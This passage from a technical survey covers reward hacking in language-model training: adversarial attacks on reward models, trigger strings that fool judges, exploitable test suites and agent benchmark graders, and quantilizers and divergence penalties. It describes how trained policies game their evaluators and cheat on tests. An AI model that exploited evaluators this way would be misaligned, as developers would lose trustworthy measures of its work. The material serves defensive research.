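Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate this loop without human labels. Their method, Adv-RM, attacks a target reward model $R_1$ with the help of a second reward model $R_2$. It trains an adversarial policy with the reward

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

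where $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the reference policy's answers, and $C$ is large enough that failing the threshold always earns less than passing it. The adversary thus looks for answers that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low.

They set $\lambda$ to around 10, with both models' scores scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model then earns the adversary a reward of 21, while one that scores 3 and 2, and may simply be good, earns −17. Weighting the models equally instead cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

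Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. People compared the adversarial answers with ordinary ones and, in 79% to 100% of cases, agreed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher. Many of the adversarial answers had obvious faults, such as incoherent text. The weaknesses differed between models, and attacks on one mostly failed on the others.

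To repair a reward model, Adv-RM pairs each adversarial answer with an above-average answer from the reference policy and labels the reference answer as better. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one.

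The repair raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, only from 83.3% to 84.0%. A developer comparing the two models on that test would see almost no difference, although the repaired one was much safer to optimize. In the experiments with a simulated true reward, the repair mostly delayed reward hacking and only slightly improved the best policy.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between two reward models indicates a low-quality answer. Its correlation with the true reward was only −0.05 on ordinary answers but −0.70 on adversarial ones. Disagreement is therefore more useful for finding exploits than for penalizing every answer during training, where it mostly adds noise until the policy starts producing unusual outputs.

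Adv-RM cannot find a bad answer that both reward models overrate, so shared errors remain, as they do in an ensemble. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, probably because the adversarial answers resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. The whole process also takes three times as much computation as ordinary training.

*ARES* (2026) repairs the policy as well as the reward model. A language-model judge finds unsafe answers but never supplies the training reward, so the policy has no direct incentive to fool it. However, *ARES* does not repair failures that the judge misses.

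### Hardening judges

The same approach works for judges that return yes or no. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for short strings that make a judge approve wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the mean number of false accepts fell from 655 to 42. The median fell from 168 to 40, so much of the drop in the mean came from preventing a few runs with very many false accepts. Across two datasets, hardening the judge this way prevented all eight collapses caused by false accepts.

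A new search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Like the half-reliable "python" trigger, such a string helps the policy only on problems where the judge accepts the string more often than the policy's honest answers. The hardened judges should therefore be fairly safe except on the hardest problems.

### Repairing test suites

Zhang's audit of weak coding tests shows where repair takes the least work. Each task's share of false accepts among the untrained model's accepted programs had a rank correlation of 0.80 with its share of undeserved reward during training. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false accepts. Rechecking the programs written during training revealed 74 tasks with weak tests that the first audit had missed because 16 samples per task were too few.

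The number of weak tests an audit finds depends on the model used to search for them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the correct patch. On the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. A test suite that looks sound when audited with one generation of models may therefore be exploitable by the next.

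Repairs can also replace false accepts with false rejects. When language models wrote new tests to block the bad patches, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct patch. Rajan therefore counts a repair only if, when run, it accepts the correct patch and rejects the exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi, a loop with this check repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for a total of \$3.60.

Developers should audit the examples they use for fine-tuning too. Rajan ran 873 recorded solutions from one coding model's training data and found that 19.4% had passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on a case the task described. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, only 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples contained reward hacking, but two of six models fine-tuned on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Filtering the examples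 by true reward removed this effect.

### Hardening agent environments

An agent that can edit files has more ways to cheat than a model that only writes an answer. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had three frontier models look for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the graders' code. The models found exploits in 22% of the tasks, and in 53% of those in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0. Many tasks had several different exploits, so fixing one often left others open.

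*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses three language-model agents to repair benchmark graders. The first tries to pass without doing the task, the second changes the grader to block the exploit, and the third checks that an honest solution still passes. The agents share successful defences across tasks, so a fix for one task can protect others before anyone attacks them.

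Restricting what the agent can reach may close many exploits at once. Thaman found that hardened environments cut the share of runs with exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Better separation between the agent and the grading process reduced exploits the most, by 41.5% when applied alone. Limiting file access reduced them by 36.9%. These figures come from testing finished models, and a policy trained in the hardened environments would have many more attempts to find the remaining exploits.

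### Whether repair converges

After repeated repairs, a particular search often stops finding exploits, but this shows only that the search can't find any that remain. Adv-RM reached this point after two rounds. The judge-hardening study found new failures by searching again, and Rajan found more than twice as many exploitable tasks with a stronger attacker.

The size of a search for exploits matters because training is itself a very large search. Suppose an exploit appears in one of every 10,000 outputs. An audit like Zhang's, with 16 samples for each of 250 tasks, has a 67% chance of missing it. A 100-step training run in Plesner and colleagues' study generated about 96,000 outputs, enough that the exploit would almost certainly appear several times. Reinforcement learning could then make it common. An audit by random sampling would have to be about as large as the training run to give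 much reassurance, so attacks that optimize against the evaluator are especially valuable.

Lasting progress also depends on the kind of repair. Blocking one string or one bad patch leaves similar exploits available, and the policy may switch to one of them. Preventing an agent from editing its tests removes every exploit that depends on editing them. No comparable fix exists for a reward model that judges essay quality, so its developers should expect to keep repairing it as long as the policy improves.

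Fixing the evaluator may not fix a policy that has already learned the exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty grader with an accurate one, they had to use the accurate one on every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread is probably safer than continuing to train the same policy.

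### What to measure on the policy's own outputs

Before training, a developer can sample many outputs per prompt from the starting policy, select the ones the evaluator scores highest, and label them with their true reward. These labels show how accurate the evaluator is under mild optimization, which its average accuracy does not. The prompts should include some that the policy rarely solves, because exploits gain the most reward there. A model at least as capable as the trained policy should then attack the evaluator.

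During training, the most useful number is the share of rewarded outputs that should not have been rewarded. If the true share is 10%, labelling 200 rewarded outputs gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 14%, which is narrow enough to detect a doubling. Measuring false rejects requires a separate sample of rejected outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates at the start and end of training, along with a trusted measure of true reward next to the proxy. Checking more often is better, since one collapse they describe took only about 170 steps.

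Easily computed statistics can show when to look more closely. In the experiments above, failing policies wrote very short answers or repeated the same phrase, and a sudden change in length or in the share of identical openings would have revealed the problem without any labels. These statistics can miss subtler exploits. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model detector found many artificial hacks in coding agents' work but did poorly on those that changed only the meaning of the code.

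The measure of true reward has to be independent of the training evaluator, and a better judge does not guarantee independence. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained against judges that reason before answering also learned to fool a stronger reference judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Some labels should therefore come from people or from checks that the policy cannot influence, even when a language model provides most of them.

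## Limiting the optimizer with quantilizers and divergence penalties

Repairing an evaluator fixes only the exploits that someone has found. Developers can guard against the rest by limiting how far the score moves the policy from a reference policy they trust. Exploits that the reference policy almost never produces then stay rare, however highly the evaluator scores them. This requires no knowledge of the evaluator's errors, but it restricts good outputs along with bad ones and depends entirely on the reference policy.

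### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the simplest such limit in a 2016 conference paper. A *quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's possible outputs by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests using as the reference a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. In symbols,

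$$\pi_q(y)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

No output is therefore more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Let $c(y)$ be any cost that is never negative, such as damage that the evaluator fails to notice. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c]=\sum_y\pi_q(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,c(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c]}{q}.$$

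The proof never uses the proxy reward, so the bound would hold even if an adversary had designed the evaluator. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's actions causes a disaster. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ then causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 actions, and it reaches that rate only if the evaluator ranks every disastrous action in the top 1%. A policy that always took the highest-scoring action would cause a disaster every time if the evaluator ranked a disastrous action first.

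No rule with the same guarantee earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer. If a rule made some output more than $1/q$ times as likely as the reference policy does, and only that output were harmful, the rule's expected harm would exceed the bound. The guarantee therefore caps each output's probability, and the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows.

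Taylor's paper also addresses the objection that an agent aiming only for a "good enough" result might get there by building a second agent that maximizes. A quantilizer will rarely do this if the reference policy rarely does.

The bound gives little protection against common faults. If the reference policy cheats on a hard coding task in 2% of its attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer could cheat every time. The bound is useful only when the reference policy's rate of harm is well below $q$, so quantilizers are better suited to preventing rare disasters than everyday reward hacking.

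### Best-of-N as a limited optimizer

The same bound holds for best-of-N with factor $N$. Best-of-N returns one of its $N$ samples, and a given output $y$ appears among them with probability at most $N\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so the expected cost is at most $N$ times the reference policy's. In the example, best-of-100 causes a disaster with probability at most 1 in 10,000, while best-of-1,000,000 causes one with probability 63% if the evaluator ranks disasters first.

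At the same worst-case factor, the quantilizer selects somewhat higher-scoring outputs. If scores are normally distributed, a 0.01-quantilizer's output is on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. Best-of-100 scores lower because it reaches the full factor of 100 only for the very highest-ranked outputs. Developers can approximate the quantilizer by sampling 1,000 outputs and picking one of the top ten at random, which also keeps the factor at 100.

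### Repeated choices

These factors apply to a single choice. If an agent makes $T$ choices in a row and quantilizes each one separately, a sequence of actions can become up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Suppose a disaster requires six particular steps, and the reference policy takes each with probability 1/10, so it causes the disaster once in a million tasks. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ takes all six steps every time if the evaluator overrates each one. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

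The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans, which brings the factor back to $1/q$ for the whole task. But choosing from the top 1% of plans is a far weaker filter than choosing from the top tenth at each of six steps.

Repeated training compounds in the same way. Suppose developers train a policy to imitate its own best-of-10 outputs, sample from the new policy, and repeat. After three rounds, an output can be 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start. Limiting each round separately gives little protection if developers also update the reference policy between rounds.

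### Random choice when some rewards are corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe a wrong reward in some states. It first proves that, without assumptions, no agent's worst-case loss is less than half that of the worst possible agent. This is because for any set of true rewards, there is a reversed set that could produce the same observations under a different pattern of corruption, and an agent that does well in one case does badly in the other.

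They then assume that at most a fraction $f$ of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. More precisely, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of states have a true reward below $\delta$. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $f/(1-\delta)$, and the average true reward is at least

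$$\delta\left(1-\frac{f}{1-\delta}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt f$, which gives $(1-\sqrt f)^2$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of a possible reward of 1, while ordinary reinforcement learning can lose nearly all of it. If 10% are corrupt, the bound on the agent's loss rises to 0.53.

In a small grid with one corrupt square, a standard learning algorithm settled on that square and earned a true reward of about 0.01. With four good squares, the quantilizing agent averaged 0.77 at the recommended threshold of 0.8. With only one good square it averaged 0.05, because the assumption that good squares are common no longer held. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised that average to 0.38.

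The risk also depends on whether the agent randomizes over actions or states. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, nearly every action leads to the same corrupt state, so an agent that chooses actions at random almost always ends up there. If it instead chooses at random between the two available states, it ends up there half the time. A language model's quantilizer has a similar weakness if the reference policy often uses one trick in many different wordings, because the probabilities of those wordings add up.

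### What a KL limit permits

The KL divergence that language-model training usually penalizes is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs, measured in *nats*. This average can stay low even when the ratio is very large for a few outputs.

A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99 from the reference policy. The table shows what could happen if developers imposed only one of these values as a limit and the evaluator strongly favoured an output that the reference policy produces once in a million samples.

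| Limit on the policy | Highest possible share of that output |
|---|---|
| No output more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1.0% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |

A KL *penalty* gives firmer protection if scores have a limited range. The best policy under a penalty of weight $\tau$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\tau}$. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output is more than $e^{1/\tau}$ times as likely as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the policy obeys a quantilizer's bound with that factor. The factor is about 148 at $\tau=0.2$ and grows very quickly as $\tau$ falls.

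### Heavy-tailed errors

If scores are unbounded, even a strong KL penalty can fail. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's true reward ends up no better than the reference policy's.

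Suppose an error of size $x$ has probability $x^{-2}$ under the reference policy, so an error of one million has probability $10^{-12}$. A policy that shifts one millionth of its probability to outputs with that error raises its expected error by $10^{-6}\times10^6=1$. The shift costs

$$10^{-6}\left(\ln\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-12}}-1\right)\approx1.3\times10^{-5}\ \text{nats}.$$

Shifting the same probability to errors of one billion raises the expected error by 1,000 but only about doubles the penalty. If errors had probability $e^{-x}$ instead, the penalty for the original shift would be about 1 nat. The log of the probability ratio grows slowly when the tail is heavy, so the penalty depends little on how extreme the outputs are.

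The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so heavy tails remain possible, but they are an unlikely explanation for reward hacking in these models. Graders that return only 0 or 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors.

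Light tails do not guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward. They then give an example without independence, in which the evaluator scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go mostly to mediocre outputs that were overrated by chance, and the average true reward of the selected outputs falls back to that of the reference policy. They suspect that some kind of dependence explains why true reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

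### Why a chi-squared limit is stronger

Chi-squared divergence, the measure behind Conservative Q-Learning's penalty, is the policy's average probability ratio minus 1, so it depends on the ratio itself rather than its logarithm.

Let $\bar e$ be the evaluator's average error on the reference policy's outputs. The change in average error is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,(e(y)-\bar e)\Big)\left(\frac{\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}}\right).$$

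The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Here the first sum of squares is the variance of the error and the second is the chi-squared divergence, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\;\le\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(e)}\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

If the evaluator's errors on reference outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 9 from the reference policy can be overrated by at most 0.3 more, on average, than the reference policy is. Developers can estimate the standard deviation by labelling a random sample of reference outputs, although the sample may miss rare, very large errors.

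In the heavy-tailed example, shifting one millionth of the probability to an output with probability $10^{-12}$ produces a chi-squared divergence of $(10^{-6})^2/10^{-12}=1$. Shifting it to errors of one billion produces a divergence of one million. The divergence is the square of the gain whatever the size of the error, so extreme outputs no longer give a larger gain for the same divergence.

That example is a borderline case, though, because the inequality needs a finite variance. If errors of size $x = 10$, 100, 1,000 and so on each have probability $x^{-2}$, each size adds about 1 to the variance, so the variance is infinite. A policy can then raise its expected error by 1 with a chi-squared divergence of only $1/K$ by spreading the increase over $K$ sizes. If the probabilities are $x^{-3}$ instead, the variance is finite and the chi-squared limit works, while the original shift still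 has a KL divergence of only about $2.7\times10^{-5}$ nats.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this inequality to determine when optimizing a proxy is safe. It introduced the assumption that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ on the reference policy's behaviour, which Liu, Sun and Zheng later adopted. It defines reward hacking as getting less true reward than the reference policy. In its traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the automated cars drive like people. A policy trained on average speed blocks the highway's on-ramps, so the cars already on the highway drive fast while the others wait indefinitely.

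Write $\Delta\hat r$ and $\Delta r$ for the policy's gains in proxy and true reward over the reference policy, each in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta r\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\Delta\hat r-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the difference between the standardized proxy and $\rho$ times the standardized true reward. This difference has variance $1-\rho^2$. In the earlier example with $\Delta\hat r=2$, $\chi^2=8$ and $\rho=0.9$, the bound guarantees that the standardized true reward rises by at least 0.85, slightly less than the 0.93 guaranteed by Liu, Sun and Zheng's bound. The two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases.

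Under this bound, harder selection needs a higher correlation to guarantee an improvement. With normally distributed proxy scores, sampling from the top half guarantees an improvement if $\rho$ is above 0.60. The threshold rises to 0.81 for the top tenth and 0.96 for the top hundredth.

Even a high correlation may not help the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which both rewards could rise but no policy makes the bound positive, because much of the correlation comes from differences between situations that the policy doesn't control. A reward model could have the same problem if its scores mostly reflect how hard each prompt is. Developers should therefore measure the correlation between the two rewards across different answers to the same prompt.

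For agents, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to *occupancy*, meaning how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the choices made in each state. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step makes choices close to the reference policy's, yet patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two penalties are the same.

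They tested both penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
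| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In all five settings, training without a penalty ended with lower true reward than the reference policy, and the occupancy penalty prevented this. Its advantage over the KL penalty was large for glucose and the gridworld, but for the chat model it was smaller than the variation between runs. The table shows each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, but a developer who could measure true reward well enough to choose that weight would have less need for a proxy.

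The occupancy penalty is only as accurate as the network that estimates the probability ratios. Liu, Sun and Zheng prove a bound on the estimate's error that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, their network detected no unvisited states for any policy, and they could not tell whether there were none or the network had missed them.

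A language model's probabilities are available directly, but chi-squared divergence grows quickly with length. If a policy's chi-squared divergence is 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the divergence for the whole text is $1.01^{1000}-1$, or about 21,000. KL divergence is summed across tokens, so it reaches only about 5 nats. A chi-squared limit on long outputs may therefore allow almost no change.

### Chi-squared penalties for language models

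Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization when a policy learns from a fixed set of preferences. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO treats $\tau\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as an output's implied reward, χPO uses

$$\tau\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right).$$

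Suppose the preferences imply that one output's reward is $10\tau$ higher than another's, and the other output's probability has not changed. DPO has to make the better output 22,000 times as likely as before, while χPO has to make it only 8.8 times as likely. χPO's guarantee requires the data to cover just one good policy, as with the lower bounds in the earlier section on pessimism. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the case for χPO is mainly theoretical.

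*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) moves the penalty from training to the choice among sampled answers. In its analysis, $\varepsilon$ is the evaluator's root mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs, and $C$ is 1 plus a good policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. Any method of choosing answers does worse than the good policy by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$ in some cases. Best-of-N matches this limit only if developers tune $N$ and no output is much more likely under the good policy than under the reference. If $N$ is too large, true reward falls.

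Their alternative accepts or rejects sampled answers so as to imitate the best policy under a chi-squared penalty of weight $\beta$. With the penalty written as $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, that policy is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left(0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose five equally likely answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\beta=0.1$. Then $\lambda=0.5$, and the policy gives the first answer 80% of the time and the second 20%. For scores between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than $1+1/\beta$ times as likely, or 11 times here. The quantilizer's cost bound therefore applies with a factor of 11, and drawing more samples does not weaken it.

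On GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while this method's accuracy rose and levelled off. Developers still have to choose $\beta$, but a large $N$ no longer lowers accuracy.

### The performance cost

The quantilizer's proof applies to any nonnegative quantity, including true reward, so the same bound limits rare discoveries as much as rare disasters. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer solves it at most once in 10,000, even with a perfect evaluator.

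How much this matters depends on the task. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing agent that learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect that a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the score and choose among many winning strategies. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, the occupancy penalty kept 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

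The limit sacrifices less performance when the reference policy is more capable. If the reference policy already succeeds in 20% of attempts, raising probabilities by up to a factor of 5 could be enough to succeed nearly every time, while disasters would become at most five times as common. The limit is hardest to accept for problems far beyond the reference policy's ability, but some of these, such as formal proofs, can be checked almost without error, which makes the limit mostly unnecessary.

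### A setting that looks safe until it isn't

Developers have to choose $q$, $N$ or the penalty weight without knowing how common the exploits are. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant warn that a proxy may appear to work under weak optimization and then fail sharply under stronger optimization. In that case, developers would learn little about the next stronger setting by testing a mild one.

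Lowering the weight $\tau$ on a KL penalty can make an exploit go abruptly from rare to dominant. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs, the exploit scores 1 and everything else scores 0. The exploit then makes up 0.015% of the optimal policy's outputs at $\tau=0.2$, 2.2% at $\tau=0.1$ and 99.8% at $\tau=0.05$. A developer who saw good results at 0.2 and decent ones at 0.1 would have little warning that the exploit takes over at 0.05.

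A quantilizer's behavior changes more gradually. The top 0.5% of outputs lie within the top 1%, so halving $q$ can at most double the rate of any fault. Developers can measure the rate at one setting and know it will be at most twice as high when they halve $q$. This works for common faults, but developers would need about 30,000 outputs without a disaster to be 95% confident that disasters occur in fewer than one in 10,000. If a single disaster is unacceptable, they have to choose $q$ based on an argument about the reference policy instead of a test.

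### When the reference policy is learned

A person's behaviour might be a trustworthy reference, but developers have only a model trained to imitate it. Suppose the person would never take some disastrous action, and the imitator gives that action a probability of one in a million. This raises the imitator's training loss on the person's data by about a millionth of a nat per action, far too little to detect. The quantilizer then multiplies that probability by up to $1/q$.

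In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable policy could exploit this systematically. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns probability to many possible models of the person it imitates. In a situation unlike any in its data, the imitator is uncertain what the person would do, so it gives some probability to every simple pattern of behaviour. A policy can easily bring about such a situation and then follow a simple pattern that earns high reward. The KL penalty for doing so depends mostly on how simple the pattern is to describe, even if the person would never act that way. If the imitator gives a pattern an initial weight of one in a million, the total penalty for following it is at most about 14 nats, however long the policy continues.

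Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show this failure exactly, but they fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice. A stricter chi-squared or ratio limit helps only in part, because it still measures distance from the imitator. They propose changing the reference instead, so that the policy avoids anything the person *might* not do. This requires the imitator to be more cautious where it is uncertain.

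### Pessimism's Paradox

Another way to be cautious is to keep the policy close to its reference during offline training, before reinforcement learning. In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that this made later reward hacking worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on general chat preferences, using three settings of the parameter that holds the policy near its reference. They then trained each version on GSM8K problems against three small reward models and compared the proxy reward with the share of correct answers.

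Their damage measure divides each of the two rewards by its starting size, then sums the gap between them over the steps where the proxy was higher. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation, but from only three conditions. Three unrelated numbers would fall in that order one time in six, so the result is not statistically significant, although the paper says it is. The measure is also fragile. In the least conservative run, the gap swung to about −3 million, perhaps because a starting reward was close to zero, and the total leaves this out because it ignores negative gaps.

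The evidence for the paper's explanation is weaker still. The paper proposes that conservative training makes the policy's outputs less varied, which leads to uncertain scores that the policy then exploits. However, the three versions had almost the same entropy (a measure of variety), at 0.81 to 0.82. The derivative in the paper's appendix also implies that entropy should rise with conservatism, the opposite of what the paper claims. Disagreement between the reward models did increase, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the most conservative policy's outputs were the closest to the reward models' training data.

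The experiment also raised the penalty during reinforcement learning as the offline training became more conservative, so it can't show which of the two changes mattered. Repeating it with several runs per setting and the same reinforcement learning penalty in every run would be a much better test. Until then, developers have reason to measure reward hacking from more than one starting checkpoint, but not to prefer the checkpoint with less conservative training.

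## Limiting what an error can pay: caps, payment rules and audits

A divergence limit restricts how far the policy can move, however large the reward. Developers can also change the rewards themselves, so that the policy gains less from a mistaken score. Economists call this kind of problem *mechanism design*. A designer sets rules for who gets paid what, and tries to choose rules that still work well once people respond in the way that pays them best. Here the response comes from training, which moves the policy towards whatever earns more reward.

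### A payment rule with a limited loss

The economist Robin Hanson designed a rule whose sponsor knows in advance the most it can lose, however clever the people it pays. The rule runs a prediction market, in which people trade on future events. A share in an outcome pays 1 if that outcome happens and nothing otherwise, and an automated market maker sells shares to anyone who wants them. If traders hold $q_i$ shares in outcome $i$, the *logarithmic market scoring rule* uses the cost function and prices

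$$C(q)=b\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{q_i/b},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

A trader who changes the holdings from $q$ to $q'$ pays $C(q')-C(q)$. The prices add up to 1 and serve as the market's probability forecast.

Suppose the market opens with no shares sold, so every price is $1/n$. If outcome $i$ happens, the sponsor pays out $q_i$ and has collected $C(q)-C(0)$. The price formula gives $q_i=C(q)+b\ln p_i$, and $C(0)=b\ln n$, so the sponsor's loss is

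$$q_i-C(q)+C(0)=b\ln p_i+b\ln n\;\le\;b\ln n,$$

because no price can exceed 1. *LOPMM* (2026) writes the same loss as $b$ times the logarithm of the closing price over the opening price.

With $b=100$ and two outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most $100\ln2$, or about 69.3. Suppose traders are betting on whether a product will launch on time. The first trader pays 69.3 for 109.9 "yes" shares, which raises the price from 0.50 to 0.75. A second trader then buys enough to raise it to 0.96. If the product launches on time, the first trader gains 40.5 and the second 24.7, so the sponsor loses 65.2. If it launches late, the traders lose 69.3 and 183.3.

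*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that the limit holds even if traders are perfectly informed. The limit covers all the traders together because each one earns only for improving on the previous price. A group therefore costs the sponsor no more than an individual, as Hanson (2007) notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. A smaller $b$ lowers the limit but makes each trade move prices further. Chen (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, shows that no alternative rule avoids this trade-off at every price.

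A trader who buys shares and sells them back breaks even, because the total payment depends only on where the market starts and ends. Developers can reward an agent that acts over many steps in the same way, for the change in a single progress score. The boat that circled a lagoon would then get no reward for a lap that returned the game to the same state. This works only if the score is consistent. Hanson, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, warns that errors in calculating probabilities can turn a market maker into a "money pump", and an evaluator that scored the same state differently on each visit would have this flaw.

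The main guarantee doesn't carry over to reward models, because the market pays according to what really happened, while a reward model's score is never checked against whether the answer was good. Traders also risk their own money, whereas a policy whose cheat fails usually scores 0, the same as for an honest failure. Finally, $b\ln n$ limits the loss on the whole market, but a cap on a reward model's score limits the reward for only one output, and the policy can receive that reward a million times during training.

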